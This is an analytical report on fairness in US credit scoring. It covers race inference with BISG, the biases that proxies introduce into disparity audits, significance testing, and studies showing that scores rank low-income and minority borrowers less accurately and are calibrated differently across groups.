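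BISG starts with the surname. Census tables give the racial make-up of everyone with a given surname, and 53% of Americans called Jackson are Black. Next comes the address. For each racial group, the method takes the share of that group's whole population that lives in the applicant's area. It then multiplies the two numbers for each group and rescales the results to add up to 1:

P(race r | surname s, area g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / sum over all races r′ of [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

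Suppose 53% of people named Jackson are Black, and a Ms Jackson lives in an area that is home to 1 in 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in 40,000 other Americans. Her probability of being Black is (0.53 / 10,000) / (0.53 / 10,000 + 0.47 / 40,000), or 82%. If the two area shares were swapped, it would be 22%.

Multiplying surname and address probabilities to estimate race is valid only if surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other. *A calibrated BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* (2023) corrects for this using voter files, which show where each surname occurs.

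Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) is weakest for Black Americans, many of whom have surnames that are also common among white Americans. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023) note that Jackson is the only one of the ten most common surnames among Black Americans whose bearers are mostly Black. They compared BISG's classifications with the race that small-business owners reported on pandemic loan applications. For every borrower BISG correctly identified as Black, it wrongly classified more than two others as Black.

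### From probabilities to a measured gap

An analyst can turn these probabilities into approval rates by assigning each person to their most likely race and comparing the resulting groups. The analyst can also split each person between races, so that Ms Jackson counts as 0.82 of a Black applicant and 0.18 of a non-Black one. Another option is to use a regression to estimate the group approval rates that best fit how approvals vary with the probabilities.

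*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) uses a small example to show how classifying people into groups goes wrong. A rich neighbourhood has 70 people from group A and 30 from group B, and a poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so 70% of A and 30% of B get loans. An analyst who knows only the addresses classifies everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B. The first row of this table shows each method's results for that lender, and the second row shows the results when the lender approves 80% of A and 40% of B in both neighbourhoods.

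| What decides approval | True gap | Classify | Split | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 | 40 | 250 |
| Race | 40 points | 16 | 6 | 40 |

In the second row, misclassification shrinks the measured gap because each assigned group includes members of the other, which brings the two average approval rates closer together. In the first row, misclassification exaggerates the gap because the errors correlate with the lender's decisions. The B applicants mislabeled as A are exactly the ones who got loans.

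Splitting is correct only if approval doesn't depend on race among people with the same name and address. Regression is correct only if approval doesn't depend on name and address among people of the same race. The first row violates this second assumption so badly that regression gives group A an approval rate of 175%, an obvious error. A milder violation would produce a wrong but plausible rate.

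Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record race. With census tract as the only proxy for race, classification overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and splitting understated them. Raising the minimum probability for assigning a race from 50% to 90% increased the share of people left out from 6.5% to 63% and made classification's overstatement worse.

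Errors in inferred race can shrink or widen a measured gap, and *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows both effects in the same data. The study inferred race for 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated theirs, using a version of BISG that includes first names. This method labelled 32% of the Black voters as white. The study then assigned each voter the average car insurance premium for their ZIP code, age and gender. By stated race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Mixing the groups as the proxy did would alone cut that gap to $1.71. But the gap measured with the proxy was $3.42, because the people it labelled Black tended to live in ZIP codes with high premiums. Location drives premiums by design in this dataset, so the overstatement might be smaller in other data.

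In small-business lending, by contrast, BISG understated the gap. Greenwald and colleagues found a gap in approval rates of 1.3 percentage points between non-Black and Black applicants when they used BISG, and 2.3 points when they inferred race from profile photographs, which agreed much better with stated race. They suggest that lenders may favour applicants whom regulators' software will classify as Black. Their evidence fits that explanation, but errors in classifying race would also shrink the measured gap on their own.

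Newer methods replace one assumption with another. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) assumes that surname has no bearing on the outcome among people of the same race, location and other recorded traits. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) drops the address and adjusts for income. In a partly simulated test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, this cut the typical error in the Black–white approval-rate ratio from 10.6 percentage points to 2.2. But the surname assumption fails if a lender treats people with Black-sounding names worse, which is one kind of discrimination an audit should catch. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) shows that a proxy alone generally cannot determine a disparity, so without such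 an assumption an analyst can report only a range.

### Area income and estimated income

Living in a low- and moderate-income (LMI) area is also a proxy for a person's own income. Meursault and colleagues' true positive rates, 85% inside these areas and 91% outside, compare people by where they live. To see what these rates could imply about people grouped by their own incomes, suppose that 30% of repayers live in LMI areas, and that 60% of repayers there have low incomes, compared with 25% elsewhere.

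If only personal income matters, the area comparison understates the gap, because each area mixes low-income people with others. The two areas differ by 35 points in their share of low-income people, so a 6-point difference between areas implies a difference of 6 / 0.35, or 17 points, between low-income people and others. If only the area matters, perhaps because local lenders report less to the credit bureaus, the area comparison overstates the gap by personal income. Since 51% of low-income repayers and 19% of other repayers live in the areas with the lower rate, that gap is 6 × 0.32, or about 2 points. The area figures are consistent with both explanations. Analysts who use ZIP codes as a proxy for race face the same difficulty, which matters in a dispute over whether VantageScore treats racial groups alike.

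Direct tests of area income against recorded income are hard to find, but Blattner and Nelson tested their proxy, the credit bureau's estimate of personal income. They matched approved mortgages to federal records of borrowers' reported income and found a correlation of 0.44 between the estimate and reported income. Among home buyers whom either measure put in the low-income group, only 28% were low-income by both. Their inferred minority status had a higher correlation, 0.57, with reported race and ethnicity. Neither check covers refused applicants, because only loans that lenders had made could be matched.

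### Small groups

Even with perfect records, a small group gives an uncertain answer. If a subgroup contains 200 repayers and the lender approved 170 of them, its true positive rate is 85%, and the standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) = 2.5 points

The 95% range runs from about 80% to 90%. If the comparison group has 2,000 repayers and a rate of 91%, the 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 5 points. Halving that margin would take roughly four times as many people.

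*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2022) offers a family of significance tests for such gaps. The test for equal opportunity compares the number of repayers approved in each group with the number expected if group made no difference. Here the lender approved 1,990 of 2,200 repayers, or 90.5%, so the expected number in the subgroup is 181, compared with the 170 actually approved. The test adds up (observed − expected)² / expected over the approved and refused repayers in both groups, which gives 7.6. Chance alone would produce a value at least that high about 0.6% of the time, so the test rejects equal opportunity at the usual 5% level.

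The same formula tests for equal approval rates when applied to all applicants, and for calibration when applied to repayment within each score band and summed over the bands. Hurlin and colleagues used the tests to compare men and women in a database of retail borrowers. The tests detected unfairness when a model used gender as an input. Most models passed without that input, though some of the most flexible ones still failed.

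Hurlin and colleagues propose these tests to replace rules of thumb such as the four-fifths rule. But a significance test shows whether chance could explain a gap, not whether the gap is large enough to matter. A lender with a million repayers in each group could fail over a gap of a tenth of a point, while the subgroup of 200 could pass with a gap of 4 points. Reporting the gap with its margin of error avoids both mistakes. The tests also assume that outcomes and group labels are correct, and more data won't remove errors from a bad proxy or from missing outcomes for refused applicants.

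Testing many subgroups raises the chance of a false alarm. Five racial groups, two sexes and two age bands make 20 subgroups. If a model is fair to all of them and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one fails at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a gap in any subgroup counts as significant only if its p-value is at most 0.25%. The 6-point gap above has a p-value of 0.6%, so it would no longer count. Testing fewer subgroups allows a less strict threshold, but a lender that checks only race and sex separately could miss a gap that affects young Black women. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a study based on 35 interviews with people who work on fair lending, found that the details of how firms test for discrimination vary widely.

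## Do scores rank low-income borrowers less accurately, and why?

Credit scores rank low-income mortgage applicants less accurately than others, according to Blattner and Nelson, whose study is the main US evidence on the question. They attribute the gap more to the credit files than to the scoring models. The gap holds up under most checks, but their explanation fits minority applicants better than low-income ones, who might be hard to rank even with excellent scoring.

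### How big is the gap?

Blattner and Nelson began with TransUnion's records of 50 million people from 2009 to 2017. They identified mortgage applicants by mortgage lenders' requests to see a credit file. They counted an applicant as refused if no new mortgage appeared in the next three quarters, so some people counted as refused had actually changed their minds. They then checked how well VantageScore 3.0 predicted applicants' defaults on debts other than mortgages over the following two years.

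| | Higher-income | Low-income | Non-minority | Minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.868 | 0.787 | 0.863 | 0.805 |
| R² | 0.951 | 0.803 | 0.790 | 0.652 |
| AUC, approved borrowers grouped by reported income or race | 0.842 | 0.746 | 0.789 | 0.764 |
| AUC for default on a mortgage | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The AUC is 9% lower for the bottom quarter of applicants by estimated income, and 7% lower for minority applicants. The score ranks a low-income defaulter above a low-income repayer about 21% of the time, compared with 13% for higher-income applicants. Blattner and Nelson used R² to measure how closely the log odds of default at each score follow a straight line. R² is 16% lower for low-income applicants and 18% lower for minority applicants.

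The income estimate may be a weak point because TransUnion derives it partly from card spending, balances and credit use, so someone with little in their file might look poor and be hard to score for the same reason. But that overlap doesn't explain the whole low-income gap, which grew to 11% when Blattner and Nelson grouped approved borrowers by the income on their mortgage applications. When they grouped these borrowers by reported race, the minority gap fell to 3%, though some of that drop probably comes from leaving out refused applicants.

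The type of debt used to measure default affects the income gap more than the minority gap. With mortgage default as the outcome, the low-income gap shrinks from 9% to about 4%, while the minority gap stays near 7%. This result is weaker evidence than the first row because it relies on an unreliable estimate of how refused applicants would have repaid a mortgage. Still, it suggests that a study of card and car-loan defaults could overstate how badly scores rank low-income people for home loans.

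These figures are from June 2021, and Blattner and Nelson revised the study in August 2024. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025) cites the revision for the same broad conclusion, that machine learning cannot make up for gaps in traditional credit data.

### Is the model at fault?

A score can rank a group badly for three reasons, which Blattner and Nelson call approximation error, data error and irreducible error. In approximation error, the model has learned patterns that fit other people better. In data error, the group's credit files contain too little information. In irreducible error, no data could predict the defaults, because they follow events such as a sudden job loss.

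To test for approximation error, they built their own models from the files of 364,979 mortgage applicants, 28% of them low-income. A model trained mostly on higher-income people might be less accurate for everyone else, so they trained a separate model for each group. They also tried a single model with the training data reweighted so that both groups counted equally.

| AUC | Higher-income | Low-income | Gap |
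|---|---|---|---|
| VantageScore 3.0 | 0.830 | 0.744 | 0.086 |
| One XGBoost model for everyone | 0.891 | 0.814 | 0.077 |
| Separate XGBoost models | 0.888 | 0.814 | 0.074 |
| One XGBoost model, reweighted data | 0.888 | 0.812 | 0.076 |

Neither separate models nor reweighted data helped low-income applicants. The income gap narrowed slightly because the results for higher-income applicants got a little worse. For minority applicants, the gap was 0.047 with a single model, 0.048 with separate models and 0.046 with reweighted data.

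Fitting separate models for low-income and other applicants didn't help with either XGBoost or logistic regression. A single XGBoost model may already fit each group separately by inferring income from the rest of the file, since a version trained to identify low-income applicants had an AUC of 0.85. That wouldn't explain the logistic regression result, though, because that method is much worse at predicting income. The separate XGBoost models also relied on similar variables in similar ways, so a missed payment or a high card balance seems to be a similar warning sign in both groups.

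Modelling still matters. Moving from VantageScore to XGBoost raised the AUC by 0.070 for low-income applicants and 0.061 for others, though part of that gain may come from training the new models on the same kind of applicants, and the same definition of default, as the test. *Credit Scores* attributes its model's better predictions for young, low-income and minority borrowers to the model's better handling of low-quality data. That is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's result, since a better model can improve predictions for borrowers with low-quality data and still rank them less accurately than borrowers with better data.

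### What is in the files

Credit scores are most accurate for people with long, varied credit files. Blattner and Nelson found an AUC of 0.72 for applicants with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. The AUC was also higher for people who had never defaulted than for those who had, and for people with a mortgage on file than for those without one. Low-income and minority applicants more often had the kinds of files for which scores are least accurate.

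To measure how much this matters, Blattner and Nelson sorted applicants into nine groups by credit file. They called a file thin if it had fewer than nine accounts over the person's lifetime or less than ten years of history, a broad definition that Ana's three accounts and four-year history easily meet. They split the thicker files by whether they included a mortgage, then divided each of the three types by the worst past lateness on record: none, up to 60 days, or 90 days or more.

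About 36% of low-income applicants had a thin credit file with a past default, compared with 14% of higher-income applicants. Only 3% of low-income applicants had a thick file with a mortgage and no history of late payments, compared with 22% of higher-income applicants.

If scores ranked both groups equally well within each kind of file, and the groups differed only in the share of people with each kind, the gap in average AUC would be 0.035, or 53% of the actual 0.066. For minority applicants, it would be 0.025, or 46% of the actual 0.054. These figures are the basis for the finding that file content explains about half the gap.

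The estimate is rough. Blattner and Nelson attribute to file content half of a gap averaged over the nine kinds of file. That gap is smaller than the gap among all applicants because it leaves out comparisons between people with thin files and people with thick ones. A low AUC also doesn't always mean that the data are uninformative. A past default is a strong predictor of another, but it can't separate borrowers who have all defaulted before, so the AUC among them is lower. Some of the half attributed to file content may therefore reflect how similar the risks are within each group.

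Most of the other half of the gap comes from people with no record of lateness. Among applicants with clean, thin files, the AUC was 0.845 for higher-income people and 0.764 for low-income ones. Among those with a past default of 90 days or more, the AUC gap between income groups was 0.02 or less in all three file types. Scores are therefore especially bad at predicting which low-income people will default for the first time.

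Missing data could explain the accuracy gap if people had defaulted on loans that the main credit bureaus never recorded. Blattner and Nelson tested one source of such data by adding payday-loan records from FactorTrust, a specialist bureau, but the AUC stayed at 0.814 for low-income applicants and 0.891 for the rest. Earlier research they cite suggests this is because payday borrowers are usually behind on their ordinary debts too, so their credit files already show missed payments. Other missing data, such as the bank-account records they mention, might help more.

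The other possible explanation is that low-income borrowers' lives are less predictable. Earlier studies found that recessions hit the earnings of low-income and minority workers harder, and a household without savings may default after one bad month. As suggestive evidence, Blattner and Nelson report that about 3% of low-income people with clean credit files later became at least 90 days late, compared with 1% of higher-income people. This shows that first defaults are more common among low-income people, but not that they are harder to predict.

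Thin files can also persist because a person who is refused credit adds no new accounts, so the next lender sees the same sparse record. Blattner and Nelson call this credit score hysteresis, borrowing economists' term for unemployment that persists after its original cause has gone. Blattner told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the data are "flawed for all sorts of historical reasons".

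### What a noisy score costs an applicant

To estimate how much these differences affect lending, Blattner and Nelson built a model of a mortgage lender. Each applicant has a true chance of repaying, which the lender can't see. The lender sees a credit score, which equals the true log odds of repaying plus a random error, or noise. It also sees a second signal that stands for everything else in the application, such as income and home equity. It combines them with what it knows about the applicant's group:

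estimate = (h₀ × group average + h₁ × score + h₂ × other information) / (h₀ + h₁ + h₂)

Each weight h is 1 divided by a variance. For h₁, it is the variance of the score's noise, so a noisier score gets less weight. For h₀, it is the variance of true risk within the group, so the group average gets more weight when members have similar true risk.

For example, suppose the average applicant in a group has log odds of 1, a 73% chance of repaying, and true log odds in the group have a variance of 4. One applicant's score corresponds to log odds of 3, or 95%. For simplicity, the lender uses only her score and the group average. If the score's noise has a variance of 1, the estimate of her log odds is (0.25 × 1 + 1 × 3) / 1.25 = 2.6, or 93%. If the noise has a variance of 4, the score and the group average get equal weight, and the estimate is 2, or 88%. A lender that requires a 90% chance of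 repayment approves her in the first case and refuses her in the second, though her score is the same.

Noise hurts these applicants because their group's average is below the lender's cut-off. If a group's average is above the cut-off, noise can lead the lender to approve people whom a precise score would show to be bad risks.

Blattner and Nelson chose the model's parameters to match real applicants' approval rates, the scores of approved and refused people, default rates, and how closely defaults track scores. They also used the extra loans that banks make before Community Reinvestment Act examinations. These extra borrowers would default about as often as the usual ones if lenders knew little about their applicants, and clearly more often if lenders knew a lot. Among low-income borrowers, 13.8% of the extra ones fell behind on their mortgage within two years, compared with 6.7% of all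 approved borrowers. The figures for minority borrowers were 6.9% and 5.5%.

In the fitted model, the typical error in a minority applicant's score is 2.2 times that in a non-minority applicant's. For low-income applicants, the ratio is only about 1.2. Blattner and Nelson then asked what would happen if each disadvantaged group had scores as precise as those of its comparison group.

| Approval rate | Minority | Non-minority | Gap | Low-income | Higher-income | Gap |
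|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 37.4% | 54.5% | 17.1 points | 35.7% | 53.5% | 17.8 points |
| With equally precise scores | 45.4% | 54.5% | 9.1 points | 36.5% | 53.5% | 17.0 points |

Equal precision would cut disparities in approvals by about half for minority applicants, but the gap in approval rates for low-income applicants would shrink by less than a percentage point. The study's abstract reports the cut of about half for disadvantaged groups, without making this distinction. The better scores would mostly help lenders avoid bad loans to low-income people. The rate of mistaken approvals would fall from 9.9% to 5.5%, while the rate of mistaken refusals would rise from 6.2% to 8.6%.

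Information beyond the score matters more for low-income applicants. When Blattner and Nelson removed this information from the model, the rate of mistaken refusals doubled to 12.6% for low-income applicants but rose only from 3.2% to 3.7% for higher-income ones.

All of these estimates rest on strong assumptions. One is that true risk and noise both follow bell curves, and Blattner and Nelson had to trim the extremes of the real score distribution to make that fit. Another is that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the other information. Lenders are also assumed to know how noisy each group's scores are and to allow for it, although the law bars them from using race. They are assumed to break even, to lose 40% of the loan when a borrower defaults, and not to charge riskier applicants more. The last assumption is that the same people apply however good the scores are.

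The evidence on extra borrowers comes only from refinancing in low- and moderate-income (LMI) areas, so it covers existing homeowners and not first-time buyers. It is also weak for low-income borrowers, because the 13.8% figure has a standard error of 7.9 points and is therefore compatible with a rate near zero or near 30%. Blattner and Nelson advise more caution about the low-income estimates than about those for minority borrowers.

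### Noisier scores or more similar people?

Unpredictable events could lower the AUC for low-income applicants by making their true chances of repaying more alike. If repayment depends mainly on who loses a job next year, a lender could not use any credit file to tell two applicants apart today.

Blattner and Nelson's model estimates how widely true risk varies in each group and how noisy the group's scores are. The variance of true risk is much lower among low-income applicants than among higher-income ones (4.5 against 21.1), while the variance of the noise in their scores is only slightly higher (0.48 against 0.32). Minority applicants also have a lower variance of true risk than non-minority applicants (16.0 against 28.7), but the variance of the noise in their scores is about five times as large (2.46 against 0.50).

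Putting these estimates back into the model shows how much each one contributes to the AUC of the score alone. A perfect score here would give each applicant's true chance of repaying, but not whether they will repay.

| AUC | Comparison group | Disadvantaged group | If its scores were equally precise | If its scores were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Minority | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

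Making scores equally precise across groups would close a little over half of the gap for minority applicants but only about 6% of the gap for low-income applicants. Even perfect scores would leave about four-fifths of the low-income gap. In the model, scores rank low-income applicants badly mainly because these applicants differ little from one another in their chances of repaying.

These shares are rough. The model's AUCs are well above the 0.87 and 0.79 in the actual data, so it probably exaggerates how widely risk varies, and every low-income estimate relies on the weak evidence about extra low-income borrowers. But the calculation uses the study's own numbers and reproduces its simulated gaps (10% for income and 5% for minority status) to within about a percentage point. It also explains why more precise scores barely change low-income approvals.

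Blattner and Nelson have good evidence that the model is not the main cause of the gap for either group. They have weaker evidence that the low-income gap comes from poor data rather than from borrowers' risks being similar or unpredictable. A more direct test is to add data and see whether the ranking improves.

### Does adding data help?

Zhao and Cochran, of the non-profit research group FinRegLab, did this with bank-account records. They linked credit files to accounts held by a data aggregator, a company that collects people's bank transactions with their permission. They used the records, which cover income, spending and balances, to predict default within 12 months on credit accounts opened between April 2018 and March 2019. They classed people as lower-income if no more than $51,000 had come into their bank accounts in the past year, not counting transfers between those accounts.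 That was about 80% of the national median household income after an allowance for tax.

| AUC | Lower-income | Higher-income | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score alone | 0.821 | 0.867 | 0.046 |
| Credit score and bank data, logistic regression | 0.826 | 0.872 | 0.046 |
| Full credit file, XGBoost | 0.843 | 0.884 | 0.041 |
| Full credit file and bank data, XGBoost | 0.849 | 0.886 | 0.037 |

Adding bank data to a credit score raised the AUC by 0.005 in both groups and left the gap unchanged. Adding it to an XGBoost model that already used the full credit file raised the AUC by 0.006 for lower-income people and 0.002 for the other group, which closed about a tenth of the remaining gap. At least in this sample, bank records contain only a little information about lower-income borrowers that credit files miss.

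In a simulation by Zhao and Cochran, adding bank data to the credit score made predictions more accurate but reduced loan approvals for lower-income people. The simulated lender cautiously refused anyone whose predicted chance of default was above 3%. It approved 41.4% of lower-income people using the credit score alone, and 38.2% when bank data was added in a logistic regression. Approvals of higher-income people rose from 69.7% to 71.5%, so the gap between the groups widened from 28 to 33 percentage points.

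The lender also approved fewer of the lower-income applicants who went on to default, 5.2% instead of 6.2%. Even if one in five lower-income applicants defaulted, this would explain only 0.2 points of the 3.2-point fall in approvals, so nearly all the extra refusals went to people who would have repaid. A likely reason is that bank records reveal income, which credit scores leave out. People with low incomes default more often on average, so a model with access to income will give them all worse scores, including those who would have repaid.

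Lower-income borrowers fared better when the models had richer credit data. In the XGBoost models that used the full credit file, adding bank data cut their approval rate by 0.9 points, from 43.0% to 42.0%, which was still above the 41.4% who passed on the score alone.

The sample limits what these results can show about the people with the worst data. Everyone in it had opened a new account, so a lender had already approved them. Only 13% were lower-income. About 2,000 lacked a conventional credit score, and about 3,000 more had scores but no more than two accounts. Zhao and Cochran considered these groups too small for reliable results. They believe bank data would have helped more in a sample with more such people, but they can't confirm this with their data. Two large lenders, JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, supported the work.

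Bank records can help lenders assess people who have no credit file. A model that used only bank records had an AUC of 0.78 with logistic regression and 0.80 with XGBoost, compared with 0.87 for the credit score. A lender that has both would not replace the credit score with bank records, but an AUC of 0.80 is far better than guessing. However, most people in the sample had long credit histories, and bank records may predict less well for those who have never borrowed.

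Many people could be affected. Equifax estimated in 2022 that 62 million Americans had thin files, meaning two or fewer accounts, a stricter definition than Blattner and Nelson's. Zhao and Cochran estimate that lenders could use bank data to score between 18 and 40 million adults who lack a conventional score. The upper figure is too high because it is based on 50 million people without scores, while the CFPB's count for 2020 is about 32 million. If 80% of those 32 million have usable bank accounts, the same share used in the upper estimate, the total is about 26 million.

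Evidence from business lending suggests that the gains can be uneven within a group. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) tested bank data on loans to small firms. In announcing the results, FinRegLab reported better default predictions for every type of borrower it examined. The gains were especially large for owners who had both low personal credit scores and firms less than five years old, and were larger than for all low-score owners or all young firms.

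Rent and utility payments are the other obvious candidates, since reporting on-time payments would add positive information to files like Ana's. But comparisons of predictive accuracy by income, with and without these payments, are hard to find, so there is no equivalent figure for the 0.005 gain from bank data.

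## Does the same score mean the same risk in every group?

A score can rank people fairly well within each group even if the same score corresponds to different default rates in different groups. In the United States, people who grew up in low-income families fall behind on their debts more often than people from high-income families with the same credit score. The largest study of this is by Bakker and colleagues, who matched credit files to census and tax records.

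### Default rates at a score of 650

Bakker and colleagues took the 2016 VantageScore 4.0 of people born between 1978 and 1985 and checked who fell 90 or more days behind on a debt by 2020. They followed people for four years instead of the usual two because the credit files they used come at four-year intervals.

| Group | Average score, 2020 | Of those scoring 650 in 2016, share who fell behind within four years |
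|---|---|---|
| Parents in the top fifth of incomes | 740 | 43% |
| Parents in the bottom fifth | 630 | 54% |
| Asian | 741 | 39% |
| White | 701 | 47% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 622 | 51% |
| Hispanic | 659 | 52% |
| Black | 601 | 61% |

At a score of 650, people from the bottom fifth were about a quarter more likely to fall behind than people from the top fifth, and Black people were about 30% more likely to fall behind than white people. The average scores in the table are for the same birth years. Among adults of all ages, the averages are 719 for white people and 621 for Black people. Black people score 75 points lower on average than white people whose parents had the same income, so family income doesn't account for the racial difference in scores.

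The default gaps also appear among people with no late payments on their 2016 file. Bakker and colleagues found similar gaps when they replaced VantageScore with their own prediction from credit-file data, so the gaps probably come from what the files contain rather than from VantageScore's formula.

Among borrowers who just pass a cutoff of 650, those from poor families will therefore default more often than those from rich families. By this measure, scores are too generous to groups with lower average scores. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if scores took race into account and repayment stayed the same, the gap in average scores between Black and white people would grow from 100 points to about 130.

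### How noise can produce the gap

A gap like this can arise even if credit files are equally accurate for everyone. Suppose a file shows either a good record or a bad one, and is correct for 80% of repayers and 80% of defaulters. In a group with 800 repayers and 200 defaulters, 640 repayers and 40 defaulters have good records, so 94% of the people with good records repay. In a group with 500 of each, 400 repayers and 100 defaulters have good records, so only 80% of the people with good records repay. The rate is lower in the second group because it has more defaulters who can wrongly receive good records.

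For scores that run along a scale, the same idea gives a formula:

E[risk | score, group] = group mean + reliability × (score − group mean)

The left side is the best estimate of a person's risk, given their score and their group. It uses the same scale as the score, so a higher number means a safer person. Reliability is the share of the variation in a group's scores that reflects real differences in risk:

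reliability = variance of true risk / (variance of true risk + variance of noise)

Reliability ranges from 0, when the score is all noise, to 1, when it has no noise. The formula is exact when true risk and noise both follow bell curves, as in Blattner and Nelson's lending model. They relate their model to earlier work, including a 1977 paper by the economists Dennis Aigner and Glen Cain on how employers judge job applicants from imperfect test results.

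Suppose reliability is 0.8 in both groups, and use the average scores of 740 and 630. For two people who score 650:

top fifth: 740 + 0.8 × (650 − 740) = 668

bottom fifth: 630 + 0.8 × (650 − 630) = 646

The estimate moves up for the person from the rich family and slightly down for the person from the poor one, because each estimate moves towards the average for that person's group. The 22-point difference is the 110-point gap in averages multiplied by 1 − 0.8, and it is the same at every score.

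A rough calculation shows how much noise in the scores would produce the real gap. Default rates of 43% and 54% mean that the odds of repaying are 1.56 times as high for the top fifth. That is a difference of about 25 points on the scale used for Ana's score, where every 40 points doubles the odds. To produce it, noise would have to make up a little under a quarter of the variation in scores within each group (a reliability of 0.77). VantageScore's real scale may differ from Ana's, which would change this figure.

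When groups with the same score default at different rates, a scoring company can't remove the gap by rescaling its scores. It can match each score to the default rate of everyone who has it, but that rate is an average over the groups. To separate the groups, the model would need group membership or information closely related to it.

The simplest version of this explanation, in which scores are equally reliable for every group, doesn't fit the racial gap. The average scores of Black and white people are 100 points apart, while those of the top and bottom fifths by parental income are 110 points apart. Equal reliability would therefore produce a larger difference in default rates by income than by race. At a score of 650, however, the difference is 14 percentage points by race and 11 by income. Noisier scores for Black people could explain this. With a reliability of 0.6 for Black people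 and 0.8 for white people, the estimates for a score of 650 are 630 and 660. That 30-point difference is close to the 33 points that the actual default rates imply on Ana's scale.

Unequal reliability also makes the gap vary with the score. In the same example, the estimates are equal at a score of 500 and 50 points apart at 750. In the July 2025 version of their study, Bakker and colleagues report that default gaps are smaller at low scores and larger at high ones. This pattern is only modest support for this explanation, because nearly everyone with a score below 500 falls behind, so the gap there would be small in any case.

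The change in gaps with age is better evidence that noise matters. Bakker and colleagues found the largest gaps among people in their early to mid twenties, whose files are short. The gaps narrow by age 30, as repayment histories grow, but then stay about the same for the rest of people's lives. In the formula, raising reliability from 0.6 to 0.8 halves the gap if the group averages stay the same.

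Noise here means everything relevant to a person's risk that the file misses, including savings, job security and relatives who could help with a bill. In the 2025 version by Bakker and colleagues, more than a decade of income records explained, among people with the same score, about 40% of the gap in risk by parental income and only 20% of the gap between Black and white people. Much of what the files miss is therefore something other than income.

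### Scores of people who repaid

A check for balance, which compares the scores of people with the same repayment outcome, shows bias in the opposite direction. In the 2025 version of their paper, Bakker and colleagues looked at people who did not fall 90 days behind between 2016 and 2020. Among them, people from the bottom fifth of parental income scored about 76 points lower than those from the top fifth (72 in the paper's more detailed section), and Black people scored about 70 points lower than white people.

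The May 2026 version gives 75 points for race but only 41 points for parental income. The income figure is probably smaller because it compares the upper and lower halves of parental income, not because the gap shrank, although the text still describes a comparison of the top and bottom fifths. The gap among everyone in that calculation, whether or not they repaid, is 70 points. The 2020 averages for each fifth imply a gap of about 66 points between the halves, compared with 110 between the top and bottom fifths. Bakker and colleagues also define high and low parental income as above and below the median elsewhere in the study. If the figures do compare halves, about three-fifths of the gap in scores remains among people who repaid.

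The gap is much smaller among people who had no late payments between 1997 and 2020. In this group, people from the bottom fifth had 2012 scores about 12 points lower than people from the top fifth, according to Bakker and colleagues. Since their payment records are equally good, the difference must come from other parts of the file, such as how much of their card limits they use or how long they have had accounts.

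Parents can affect some of those other parts directly, for example by adding a child to a credit card as an authorised user, which puts the account on the child's file. Bakker and colleagues found that differences in these accounts explain at most 19% of the 2008 score gap between people with above-median and below-median parental income. The age and type of a person's first account explained another 2%. Late payments, collections and bankruptcies, including those of people who have since kept up with their debts, explained a further 66%.

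A balance gap can arise without noise, as it did in the three-band example, where the scores were perfectly calibrated. Here the scores fail both the calibration and balance tests, in opposite directions, and correcting one failure would make the other worse. Adding race to the model would lower the scores of Black people on average, including those who go on to repay.

A lender deciding how much risk it takes at a given score needs the default rates, but a borrower from a poor family who always pays has more reason to care about the balance gap, because the lower score can mean a refusal or a higher interest rate. Bakker and colleagues conclude that only reducing the differences in default rates themselves would remove both gaps.

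### The Federal Reserve's earlier evidence

The calibration gap has been known since at least 2007, when the Federal Reserve published its *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects*. A 2003 law had required the Fed to study how credit scoring affected different groups. Its staff took 301,536 TransUnion credit records from June 2003, added race and other details from Social Security records, and checked who fell behind on payments over the next 18 months. They used two commercial scores, one of them an early VantageScore, and a third that they built themselves.

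At similar scores, Black people, single people and residents of low-income census tracts did worse on their loans than the population as a whole. Asian people, married people, recent immigrants and residents of higher-income tracts did better. Income here is measured by neighbourhood, so this finding supports the parental-income result using a different definition of income.

The Federal Reserve also tested whether Black borrowers did worse because they paid higher interest rates or borrowed from different kinds of lenders, a question the newer study leaves less settled. Staff examined loans that people took out after the date of their score and found that loan terms and interest rates explained virtually none of the difference. This check also matters for lenders because it concerns new loans, while the results of Bakker and colleagues include debts that people already had.

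Another possibility was that some items in credit files act as stand-ins for race. To test this, the staff re-estimated their own model using only white people's files, so that no item could gain weight merely by identifying Black borrowers. Average scores barely changed, and Black borrowers still did worse than their scores predicted.

### VantageScore's tests

The company VantageScore reports that its scores have no such gap. It treats equal default rates across groups at the same score as a critical requirement of credit scoring (VantageScore, 2023). According to Bakker and colleagues, the 2022 user guide for VantageScore 4.0 reports a test on data from 2014 to 2016 that found no bias against any racial or ethnic group.

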